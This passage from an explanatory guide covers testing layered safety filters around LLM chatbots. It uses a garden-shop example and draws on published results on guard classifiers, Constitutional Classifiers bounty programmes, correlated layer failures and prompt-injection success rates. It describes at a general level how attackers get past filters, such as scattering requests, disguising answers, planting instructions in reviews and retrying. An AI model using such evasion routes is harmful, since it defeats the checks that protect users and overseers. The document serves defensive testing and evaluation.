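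On average, the verdict changed for 10.9 per cent of the questions, and 72 per cent of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24 per cent of the questions. When the filters judged finished answers, adding the passages to the question changed 8.4 per cent of verdicts. She and colleagues checked 150 of these changes by hand and found 64 per cent were for the worse. Adding just one passage caused most of the instability. Asking the filters to reason harder or warning them about the added context helped only a little.

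The garden shop's filter misses injections in reviews if it receives only the customer's question, but it classifies the question less reliably if it receives the reviews too. A review written to mislead the filter might reduce its accuracy more than an encyclopedia article would. The shop could check each document for injections when adding it to the collection and filter the customer's question separately, but She and colleagues did not test this.

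Output filters can also lack context. In one of Cognetti and Krishnamachari's set-ups, Jev judged some of the answers without seeing the questions. It blocked 13 of the 79 it received, and a person who checked those 13 found six harmless. One of the six answered a question about choking an opponent in judo, and was harmless because it concerned the sport.

Coverage also varies by language. Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, built a test set in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. Llama Guard detected 59 per cent of unsafe prompts in English and 50 per cent across all ten languages, while OpenAI's moderation service detected 60 and 29 per cent. On multilingual jailbreaks, Llama Guard detected 41 per cent and OpenAI's service 22 per cent. A filter that the researchers fine-tuned for these languages detected 97 per cent, so the gap seems to come mainly from the training data. A shop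 whose customers write in Lao or Burmese cannot rely on results from English tests.

### Multiplying the layers

For harm to reach the user, the request has to pass the input filter, the model has to comply, and the answer has to pass the output filter. The probability that all three happen is

$$P(\text{harm reaches user}) = P(I)\times P(M \mid I)\times P(O \mid I, M)$$

where $I$ means that the input filter lets a harmful request through, $M$ that the model complies and $O$ that the output filter lets the answer through. The vertical bar means "given that". The model's relevant failure rate is therefore its rate on requests that have already passed the input filter, and the output filter's is its rate on harmful answers to those requests.

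*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that multiplying the layers' separate failure rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. People often multiply them without accounting for dependence between layers, which is tempting because the resulting risk looks so low. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten can reduce the risk to one in ten billion.

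The shortcut can mislead badly. Suppose a service receives 20,000 harmful requests, and each of its three layers independently misses 10 per cent of them. It would let through one request in 1,000, or 20 in all.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the requests are disguised so that they are hard for every layer to recognise. The input filter lets through 50 per cent of these, the model complies with 60 per cent of those that reach it, and the output filter misses 50 per cent of the resulting answers. The rates for the plain requests stay the same.

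| | Requests | Chance of a leak | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19,000 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 19 |
| Disguised | 1,000 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 150 |
| Total | 20,000 | | 169 |

The disguised requests make up 5 per cent of the total but cause about 90 per cent of the leaks. A developer who tested each layer separately on this mixture would find miss rates of 12, 12.5 and 12 per cent, all close to the original 10. Multiplying these rates predicts 36 leaks, less than a quarter of the true number.

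Within each group in the example, the layers fail independently. Their failures are correlated overall only because some requests are harder for all of them. Real layers seem to behave similarly. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven jailbreak defences protecting one open model, including word-level filters, a safety classifier and two probes that use the model's activations. Misses were correlated in all 15 pairs of defences that the researchers could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75, and more requests got past the combined defences than multiplying their individual miss rates predicted. Almost all of the correlation disappeared when the researchers grouped the requests by difficulty.

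Those correlations are large. In the invented example, no two layers have a correlation coefficient above 0.1, and multiplication is still wrong by a factor of nearly five.

According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), two defences may be weak on the same subjects when attacked separately, even if no single prompt gets past both. In a real service each prompt has to pass every layer, so testers need to run the same prompts through all of them. The study also examined two probes that use the same network and were trained on the same examples, and so would be expected to share weaknesses. Their correlation was 0.646, only 0.026 above the study's baseline. These layers appear to fail together more because some requests are difficult than because the layers have similar designs.

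*CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, tries to allow for shared failures with a formula:

$$P_{\text{correlated}} = P_{\text{independent}}^{\,1-\rho}\times P_{\text{worst layer}}^{\,\rho}$$

At $\rho = 0$ the layers are independent, and at $\rho = 1$ the stack is only as good as its worst layer. With three layers that each miss 10 per cent, $\rho = 0.5$ gives one leak in 100 instead of one in 1,000. Varying $\rho$ shows how sensitive a design is to the assumed dependence between its layers, but the right value for a service has to come from testing the layers together.

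Multiplication can work well when nobody is disguising anything. Cognetti and Krishnamachari put 720 harmful requests, mostly plain ones, to a small Qwen model with and without Jev as an input filter. Without the filter, the model answered 73.2 per cent. With it, 22 requests reached the model, which answered 17 of them:

$$\frac{22}{720}\times\frac{17}{22} = 3.1\% \times 77\% \approx 2.4\%$$

Using the model's overall rate of 73.2 per cent instead of 77 would have given 2.2 per cent, almost the same result. But 22 requests is a very small sample, and this model refused so little that the filter accounted for nearly all the protection. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as an answer. In a sample of 40 such answers from the unfiltered model, 34 were harmful.

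### Comparing filters in a complete service

Xin and colleagues tested six filters with seven models and a range of published jailbreaks. They argue that a jailbreak should count as successful only if it gets past both the filters and the model's refusals. They found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack they tried. Earlier studies that tested models alone probably overstated the danger to services with filters.

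That finding needs to be read beside the filters' results on ordinary requests. Xin and colleagues paired 417 harmful requests with 417 harmless ones on the same topics, with no jailbreak in either set:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
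| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a filter | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |

PromptGuard caught most of the jailbreaks, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its flags don't help tell the two apart. The main finding does not depend on PromptGuard, because o3 let through fewer than 5 per cent of jailbreak attempts in most combinations of model and attack. o3 added a delay of seven seconds, cost about one US cent per exchange and flagged one in seven harmless questions. Those questions were unusually hard, such as a request for the history of bomb technology, so o3 would probably flag less of a garden shop's ordinary traffic.

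Llama Guard looks like the best compromise in the table, but it was much less consistent against jailbreaks. It let through between none and nearly half of the attempts, depending on the model and the attack. Xin and colleagues also noticed that two Llama models were harder to jailbreak than the others, but the attacks that did succeed on them were harder for the filters to detect. This matches the invented example, where the requests that defeat one layer are the most likely to defeat the next.

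This comparison used published jailbreaks, most of which were not designed to get past a filter. Testers who adapted their attacks to a published defence have generally found ways past it, and Cognetti and Krishnamachari cite research that found the same for pipelines with several filters.

Many developers use the filters that come with a cloud platform. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the filters of three large, unnamed platforms in tests finished before 10 March 2025. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing security products. Unit 42 used the same underlying model on each platform and turned on every relevant filter at its strictest setting. The tests included 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked elsewhere.

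| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks blocked by input filter | 53% | 91% | 92% |
| Jailbreaks blocked by output filter | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Harmless prompts blocked by input filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Harmless answers blocked by output filter | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were mathematics questions, which suggests that its strictest setting reacted to something unrelated to harm. A developer who kept the default settings might get very different results with any of the three platforms.

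### When one layer hides or undoes another

The output filters in Unit 42's tests blocked very little, partly because the model had often already refused the request, leaving no harmful content to block. Judging how good a filter is requires the number of harmful answers it received, which Unit 42's totals do not include. Refusals do not entirely explain the low figures, because Unit 42 also found some harmful answers that the output filters missed.

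An output filter matters most when the model stops refusing harmful requests, perhaps because of a new kind of injection or because the provider has updated the model. A developer who sees in the logs that the filter has blocked nothing in six months may remove it to save money, which can be a mistake. Tests that switch the layers on and off show what each contributes.

The developer's own code can also undo a refusal after the model has made it. Many applications send a request again when the answer looks unusable, and a refusal often looks unusable. Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request 5 per cent of the time. If the software tries up to three times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

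$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

A model tends to treat the same request the same way, so real attempts are not fully independent and the increase would usually be smaller. It could be larger if the software rewords the request before each attempt, as the OpenHands agent did in Chiang and colleagues' experiment.

A forced output format can also interfere with refusals. If the shop's software accepts only a product name and a price in fixed fields, the model has no valid way to decline and may fill in the fields anyway. If it apologises in a normal sentence, the software may treat the apology as an error and try again. Some systems prevent the model from producing any text outside the format, which rules out the opening words its refusals largely depend on. The developer can avoid these problems by including a field for declining and making the software accept a refusal there as a final answer.

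Falling back to another model can be worse than retrying. A service might send requests to a cheaper or older model whenever the main one fails to give a usable answer. Say the main model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests, and the backup with 20 per cent of those that the main model refused. If the software treats refusals as failures, the total is

$$2\% + 98\%\times 20\% = 21.6\%$$

so the service is slightly less safe than the backup. The fallback should start only after a technical failure, such as a timeout, and the software needs to be able to tell that apart from a refusal.

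Filters can also fail through programming errors. During Anthropic's test of its own filters, one participant seemed to have found an attack that defeated the whole system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the output filter had correctly flagged the answers, but a fault in the surrounding software kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens, so testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the problem.

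Developers may also assume that the provider is filtering for them. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was most commonly deployed with only its safety tuning and no added classifiers. Where a provider does run filters, they may cover only a few extreme dangers. The garden shop has to find out which filters run on its account, what they look for and whether anyone has to switch them on.

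### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters are probably the most thoroughly tested of those with published results. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where even a few detailed answers could matter a great deal. They are mainly meant to stop the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field.

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of the properties of household chemicals, and restricted content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. They had a language model without refusal training write requests and answers of both kinds, then varied these by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They used the results to fine-tune two Claude models as classifiers. One checks the input,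 and the other checks the answer as the model writes it, predicting at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so that the service can stop the answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 per report for getting the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, the best participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

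The researchers then took a random tenth of the prompts from the programme and measured how often they succeeded as each layer was added:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (a model without safety tuning) | about 16% |
| Safety tuning | about 14% |
| Safety tuning and input filter | 2% |
| Safety tuning and both filters | 0.5% |

The input filter stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past the model's refusals, and the output filter stopped three-quarters of the rest. The model's refusals added very little protection, partly because participants had written these prompts to defeat the classifiers. They often did this by making the question milder, which left less for the model to refuse. The way they wrote the prompts also explains why even the model without safety tuning gave a successful answer only 16 per cent of the time.

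The prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for real use. An improved version, trained to detect chemical-weapons content, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The service blocked 95 per cent of automated jailbreak attempts with these classifiers and 14 per cent without them. But the people in the bounty programme had attacked only the strict prototype, so nobody had yet shown that filters could withstand determined human attackers and remain usable.

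*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer. Further attacks on the earlier design had revealed two weaknesses. Some attacks got past the input filter by scattering pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, and others made the model word its answers so that they looked harmless without the question. Such disguises also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally but 32.3 and 49 per cent under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues worried that attackers would find disguises that reduced the model's capability less.

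Their solution was an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Running a larger classifier on every answer took a lot of computation, so they added a lighter first stage that sends it only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on activations the model has already produced. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the service combines both scores.

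| System | Computing cost of the filters | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight target questions. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no attack got that much detail on all eight. Cunningham and colleagues measured the system's refusals on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting the filter block anything.

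The savings in computing are certain, but the improvement in security is less so. At the oldest system's rate, one would expect nearly four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. The systems also protected different models, and the bounties and questions changed between tests. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but the table shows a smaller improvement, because the researchers' own version of the older design refused 0.073 per cent. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

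Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, and the errors of the probe and the classifier overlapped less. This seems to conflict with the evidence that similar filters share few weaknesses beyond the difficulty of the requests. Both findings may be right if most shared failures come from difficult requests, but some of those requests are easier to classify using a different kind of information.

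The garden shop can still judge each answer together with its question, but it cannot copy the rest of this design, because a probe needs the model's activations, which the shop doesn't have. A filter for weapons of mass destruction also wouldn't stop someone from asking how to poison a dog.

### The cost in false refusals

Each extra filter gives a harmless request another chance to be blocked. If two filters each wrongly block 1 per cent of harmless requests, and do so independently, together they stop

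$$1 - 0.99^2 = 1.99\%$$

or about 2 per cent. If they make their mistakes on the same requests, the total could be as low as 1 per cent. Overlap is therefore welcome in false alarms, though it is what makes layers leak.

Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in most services, so a two per cent false-positive rate can mean many wrongly blocked requests for each harmful one stopped. If the garden shop receives 100,000 messages a year and 50 of them are harmful, its two filters will block about 2,000 harmless messages and at most 50 harmful ones. The model will also wrongly refuse some of the messages that the filters let through.

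In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, an input filter cut the share of harmful requests answered from 73.2 to 2.4 per cent, but it also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 1.2 to 10.8 per cent. The filter blocked 24 of the 27 harmless requests that got no answer. All 250 harmless requests in the set were worded to look dangerous, so ordinary customers would be refused less often.

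They then tried a gentler arrangement, in which Jev blocked outright only requests that scored at least 0.9 for harm, passed those below 0.3, and checked the model's answers to the rest. Refusals of harmless requests fell to 4 per cent, while answered harmful requests rose to 5.6 per cent. "What is suicide?", which the simple filter had blocked, now got an answer. Most of the improvement came from blocking fewer requests at the start, since the check on answers stopped seven answers to harmful requests and six to harmless ones. Adjusting the simple filter's threshold did nearly as well, and on separate test data the extra stage did not consistently help.

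A block can also be worse for the user than a refusal. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* found that input filters lowered the quality of responses to harmful medical questions, because a stock message replaced refusals in which the model would have explained the danger or suggested something safer. If the garden shop's filter blocks a message from a woman whose dog has eaten slug killer, she gets a standard apology, when the model might have told her to ring a vet.

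## How to test the whole service

The garden shop wants its chatbot to warn the dog owner and give the would-be poisoner no help. Both outcomes depend on the rest of the service as well as the model, so the shop has to test the finished service. It also has to test some unfinished versions, because the final answers rarely show which part needs repair.

### Why a model's score does not carry over

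Most published safety scores measure models on their own. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. AIR-Bench 2024 tests models without any surrounding components. HarmBench's designers recognised that filters matter but left them out, probably because developers can configure them in so many ways. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) describes the same imbalance in security research, which focuses on the model and is hard to adapt to complete systems.

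The developer's additions can make a service less safe than its model, and the service's filters can make it safer. The model's score doesn't show which effect is larger.

Even a provider's own safety score may depend on the system prompt used in the test. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, while it worked on a fix in training. Developers who build on the same model write their own system prompts, so they don't automatically get that change. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, Anthropic's safety results for the later Claude Opus 5 were also consistently better with the claude.ai prompt than without it, and Anthropic advises developers to add comparable safeguards.

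Resistance to injection also varies with the setting in which the model runs. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The garden shop could not use either figure to predict how a planted review would affect its chatbot.

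### Finding the layer that fails

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes output testing from component testing. Output testing treats the service as a black box, while component testing examines its parts, either in isolation or by running the service with and without one of them. A small company could manage a test design that combines these methods.

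The tester writes 400 harmful questions that someone might plausibly ask this service, then makes a second version of each by adding injected instructions to the user's message. The tester sends both versions to the bare model, to the service with its filters off, and to the service with its filters on. The bare model must be the same version the service uses, with the same settings, but without the developer's prompt, documents or tools. A judge then labels every answer, and the tester has to check the judge's errors separately.

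Here are some invented results, with 400 questions in each cell:

| Set-up | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 4 (1%) | 40 (10%) |
| Service, filters off | 28 (7%) | 100 (25%) |
| Service, filters on | 4 (1%) | 60 (15%) |

When the service was tested with plain questions, the wrapper added 24 unsafe answers and the filters removed the same number, so the finished service gave four unsafe answers, as many as the bare model. If the developer ran only this test on the finished service, it would probably pass the service and conclude that the wrapper had done no harm.

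With injected instructions, the wrapper raised the number of unsafe answers from 40 to 100, and the filters reduced it only to 60. The filters missed 14 per cent of the unsafe answers to plain questions but 60 per cent of those that followed an injection. The finished service is therefore less safe under injection than the model the developer started with, even with the filters.

The middle row is a reason to examine the wrapper first, whereas a developer who saw only the bottom row might look for a better filter. The developer can test the wrapper by adding the system prompt, the documents and the tools to the bare model one at a time. IMDA similarly advises running the model with only the system prompt, without retrieval or earlier turns, to see whether the failures persist. If most of the extra 60 appear when the documents are added, the shop might label them more clearly or change the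 instructions for using them.

Using the same questions in every test makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose 25 plain questions got a safe answer from the bare model and an unsafe one from the unfiltered service, while one question went the other way. If the wrapper had no effect, the 26 changes should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance less than once in a million times. Comparing answers question by question also avoids mistaking equal failure counts for the same behavior, since the bare model's four failures and the finished service's four may be on entirely different questions.

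To measure the input and output filters separately, the developer can let both record their verdicts without blocking anything. Suppose that of the 100 unsafe answers under injection, the input filter would have stopped 25 and the output filter 15 of the other 75. The output filter would then have missed four in five of the answers that reached it, which the developer couldn't work out from only the total of 60 that passed both filters. The developer still needs a run with blocking switched on, because the surrounding software can fail to act on a correct verdict, as it did in Anthropic's test.

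### A published comparison with and without safeguards

Anthropic has published part of such a comparison for its browser agent. An automated attacker that adapted to the agent's behaviour had 100 attempts in each test environment, and each figure rests on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No added safeguards | Older safeguards | Newer safeguards |
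|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The older safeguards made almost no measurable difference for Opus 4.5, since a gap of 0.4 percentage points could easily be chance. Someone who saw only the middle column would have credited them with a success rate that was almost entirely due to the model itself. The table has no equivalent of the bare-model row, so it doesn't show how much the browser software itself added. It also measures whether the model followed injected instructions, not whether it complied with harmful requests.

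Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered. For the garden shop, this would mean counting only tests in which the search program fetched the planted review. The developer should record the attack success rate both for those tests and for all tests, because a later change to the search program could make it fetch the review more often.

### Harmless questions

A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score in all six cells, so the developer also needs to test the same three set-ups with harmless questions. Suppose the shop asks 400 of them, and the service refuses 10 with its filters off and 38 with them on. The filters have caused 28 more false refusals, which the developer can weigh against the harmful answers the filters stopped.

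XSTest, a public collection, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. IMDA warns that a specialised service may decline many of the harmless ones because they are off topic. For example, a gardening chatbot that won't discuss the plot of a crime novel is following its instructions. Questions about slug killer, weedkiller and wasp nests would be a fairer test of the shop's chatbot.

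The test set should pair some harmless questions with retrieved text that contains a planted instruction. IMDA recommends measuring both whether an attack succeeds and how well the application does its ordinary job under attack. If a malicious review keeps the chatbot from answering the dog owner's question, the service has failed her even though its output contains nothing dangerous. The set should also include documents with legitimate commands, such as "wear gloves" in a gardening leaflet, because an injection filter may mistake them for attacks.

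### GovTech Singapore's framework

Goh and Khoo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and their framework is one of the few accounts of testing complete chatbots before release. The framework starts with a list of risks specific to the service. An aerospace manufacturer might worry more about wrong technical details than about hateful language, while a company offering a virtual companion might have the opposite priorities. Goh and colleagues advise splitting a risk into smaller categories only if the developer would respond to them differently.

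GovTech's own list has three main categories: undesirable content, such as hate speech or help with crime; specialised legal, financial or medical advice; and political content. Testers choose the parts that suit the application. For example, they would not penalise a biology teaching chatbot for discussing medicine.

The test prompts should resemble what real users write, and each should target a single risk. GovTech included Singlish, Singapore's form of English, and local slang for drugs, which prompt sets written elsewhere would probably lack. The prompts also range from direct requests to disguised ones, so that testers can see how much effort it takes to make the service fail.

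The developers then provide one endpoint, an address where software can send messages and get answers, for the whole application. The tester doesn't need to know what is behind it, so the same test is easy to repeat on different services. However, the test can't identify which layer failed unless the developers provide an endpoint for each set-up.

In its pilot, GovTech wrote 1,600 basic prompts and applied attack templates to them to produce 33,600 altered ones. It used these prompts to test two chatbots intended for the public. Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed risks early enough for the development teams to deal with them before release, and that the results made the organisations involved more confident.

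The paper omits the chatbots' scores, the names of the underlying models and the judge's error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often either chatbot failed, how much the altered prompts increased the failures or whether the repairs worked. It supports the claim that a government agency can run such a test, but offers no evidence about how safe services built on language models are.

Goh and colleagues often treat refusal as a proxy for safety, because an organisation may want its chatbot to decline a subject even when a harmless answer is possible. Their example is a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. GovTech's list of safety tests also includes a question about whether two common medicines can be taken together. A score based on such questions partly measures whether the service keeps to its job, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the service gives out dangerous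 information.

Goh and colleagues also caution that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and that a poor one need not rule out release if, for instance, users have to log in. They aimed for a rough assessment of simple or common attacks by a reasonably knowledgeable user. They postponed testing multi-turn conversations, multilingual prompts, images and other media, and automated attackers, as well as testing at earlier stages of development. GovTech's *Litmus*, the testing platform that followed the pilot, can run within a team's software development process, though GovTech still lists it as a proof of concept.

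### What a sample can rule out

Suppose the garden shop runs 300 independent trials and finds no harmful answers. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

so the result is still compatible with about one failure in 100. A convenient approximation for $n$ trials without a failure is $3/n$.

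IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are sensible for finding common faults, but a service that passes all 50 prompts could still have a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent, and one that passes all 200 could still have a rate of about 1.5 per cent.

The same caution applies to the results for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that attacks on the model succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, about 2.3 per cent of scenarios could still be vulnerable. Attackers choose their scenarios, so they may succeed more often than a random sample suggests.

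A large number of prompts can be misleading when the prompts are related. GovTech's 33,600 altered prompts amount to 21 for each basic prompt. If 33,600 independent prompts produced no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.009 per cent. But if the 21 versions of each prompt tended to succeed or fail together, the test would count as only 1,600 independent trials, and the limit would be about 0.19 per cent.

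If the 21 versions come from the same 21 templates each time, the tester has in effect only 21 examples for judging whether a new kind of attack would work. Even if all 21 templates failed, up to about 13 per cent of similar techniques might still succeed. Testing thousands more questions with the same templates would not lower that limit.

### Repeated attempts

A person who wants a forbidden answer can try more than once. With a 1 per cent chance of success at each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

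$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

At the other extreme, one question in 100 might fail every time and the other 99 never. The average failure rate would still be 1 per cent, but asking the same question 100 times would not make a failure more likely. The tester can find where a service lies between these extremes by repeating each question and recording its results separately.

Published results for injection fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates at one, 10 and 100 attempts from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Gray Swan results for newer models at one and 15 attempts, and VentureBeat gives rates for Opus 4.6 at one and 200. The last column shows what independent attempts would have produced:

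| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Treating attempts as independent is a fair approximation for a few attempts but a bad one for many, presumably because attackers soon succeed on the easier targets and the rest resist almost everything. The table also shows that the success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker. With safeguards on, attackers still succeeded against Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts 57.1 per cent of the time.

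Anyone comparing such figures has to check what they count. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* distinguishes the share of attempts that succeed from the share of test environments in which at least one attempt succeeds. The second is normally higher and is a better measure of the risk from a determined attacker. A service can reduce it by limiting attempts or suspending accounts after repeated blocks, so the test should apply the same limits.

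### Fixed and adaptive testers

A fixed test sends the same prompts every time. This suits the six-cell comparison because any difference between cells must come from the service or from chance. IMDA considers fixed tests good at covering known problems but poor at finding unexpected ones. An adaptive tester adjusts each attempt based on the last answer, as a real attacker would.

Fixed tests can make a defence look complete when it isn't, as OpenAI's internal set did for the retrained GPT-5-Mini. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 includes one injection test, which uses known attacks against connectors (the links between a model and outside services). Anthropic's browser tests used an attacker that adapted, so the two companies' scores are not comparable.

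Adaptive testing can be automated. *STELLAR* (2026) describes a program that searches for failures, and compares it with random testing using the same number of tests for each. The researchers applied it to a standalone model, a navigation assistant that retrieves places from a fixed collection, and a navigation system from BMW. They used the safety questions only on the standalone model, so they did not test the safety of the wrapper even though they studied complete applications.

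*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) proposes adding software to existing scanners to push a system away from its purpose in steps of increasing force. It then weighs the failures by severity, the kinds of users and the sensitivity of the subject. A garden chatbot that fails under mild pressure needs more urgent attention than one that fails only under an elaborate attack.

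An adaptive attacker would find different prompts for each set-up, which would spoil the comparison between cells. A practical compromise is to let the attacker work on the finished service and then run every successful prompt on all three set-ups. The results need careful interpretation because, as in Anthropic's bounty programme, the attacker will have selected the prompts on which the filters are weakest.

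### Long conversations and planted text

Many failures appear only after more than one message. In a trial that IMDA describes, the testing firm AIDX examined a public health chatbot run by Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency. AIDX used about 500 ordinary test cases and 700 adversarial prompts, and had an AI agent press the chatbot over several turns. The agent exposed weaknesses such as a gradual build-up of misinformation. AIDX scored answers on a five-point scale from full refusal to full compliance, so it could record partial failures.

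For the garden shop, each conversation should count as one trial. The turns within a conversation are not independent, and a service that fails only on the tenth turn has still failed. Recording the number of turns gives some idea of how much effort the failure took. The tester also has to clear the chat history and any stored memory between conversations, or one test may affect the next.

Indirect injection needs separate tests, because testing customer messages does not show how the service would respond to a planted review. IMDA recommends listing the outside sources the application reads, placing a few altered documents in them and asking ordinary questions that cause the application to read those documents. The shop should do this on a copy of the service so that no customer receives the planted text.

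The bare model has no collection of documents, so to fill its cell in the comparison, the tester can paste the altered document into the message after the question. This shows roughly how the model treats the text, but not how it would treat the text under the label the service would give it.

The tester should first plant a harmless instruction, such as a request to end the response with an unusual word. If the word appears, the service has followed the planted instruction, and the tester can then check whether planted text also gets it to provide harmful information.

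Another trial in the IMDA guide combined the main kinds of test. The testing firm Advai examined CheckMate, a volunteer-run fact-checking service on WhatsApp that can browse web pages and read screenshots. Advai used 300 samples from PINT and 100 from BIPIA, two public injection tests, along with 386 human-written prompts designed for CheckMate. The public samples gave a quick first impression, but IMDA reports that the tests written for CheckMate were essential for finding weaknesses specific to it.

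### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version of the service that was tested. IMDA advises repeating the same tests after a significant change to the model, the system prompt, the application's design or its connections to other software. Smaller scheduled checks can use some of the original tests, and testers should add new questions in response to user complaints.

A service can change while it is being tested. *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), from the IMDA-founded AI Verify Foundation, lists platform upgrades midway through a test of Changi Airport's public chatbot as one of the difficulties. Testers cannot simply combine results from before and after an upgrade, but recording the version of every part of the service with each answer at least shows which results came from which version.

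If the provider allows it, the developer can keep the service on one model version and move to a new one only after testing. Documents are harder to control, because a shop may receive customer reviews every day. The garden shop could check each new document for planted instructions, run a small set of questions weekly, and run the full comparison only when the model, prompt or filter changes.

A repair can cause new failures, so the developer should rerun the full set of questions, not only those that failed. IMDA recommends doing this after any change to the system prompt. The developer should also withhold some questions from the people making repairs. Otherwise they may adjust the prompt until the service passes the questions they have seen but still fails similar ones.

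Small changes between rounds may be due to chance. If the finished service gives 60 unsafe answers out of 400, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 19 per cent, even if the questions are independent. A drop to 54 in the next round would be weak evidence of improvement unless a question-by-question comparison clearly showed one.

### Public benchmarks and tools

A small developer will probably start with existing material. IMDA lists several collections, and they differ mainly in which part of a service they can test:

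| Benchmark or tool | What it provides | What it can test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate safety benchmark | Plain harmful prompts, 1,200 of them public | Model or whole service | No injected instructions |
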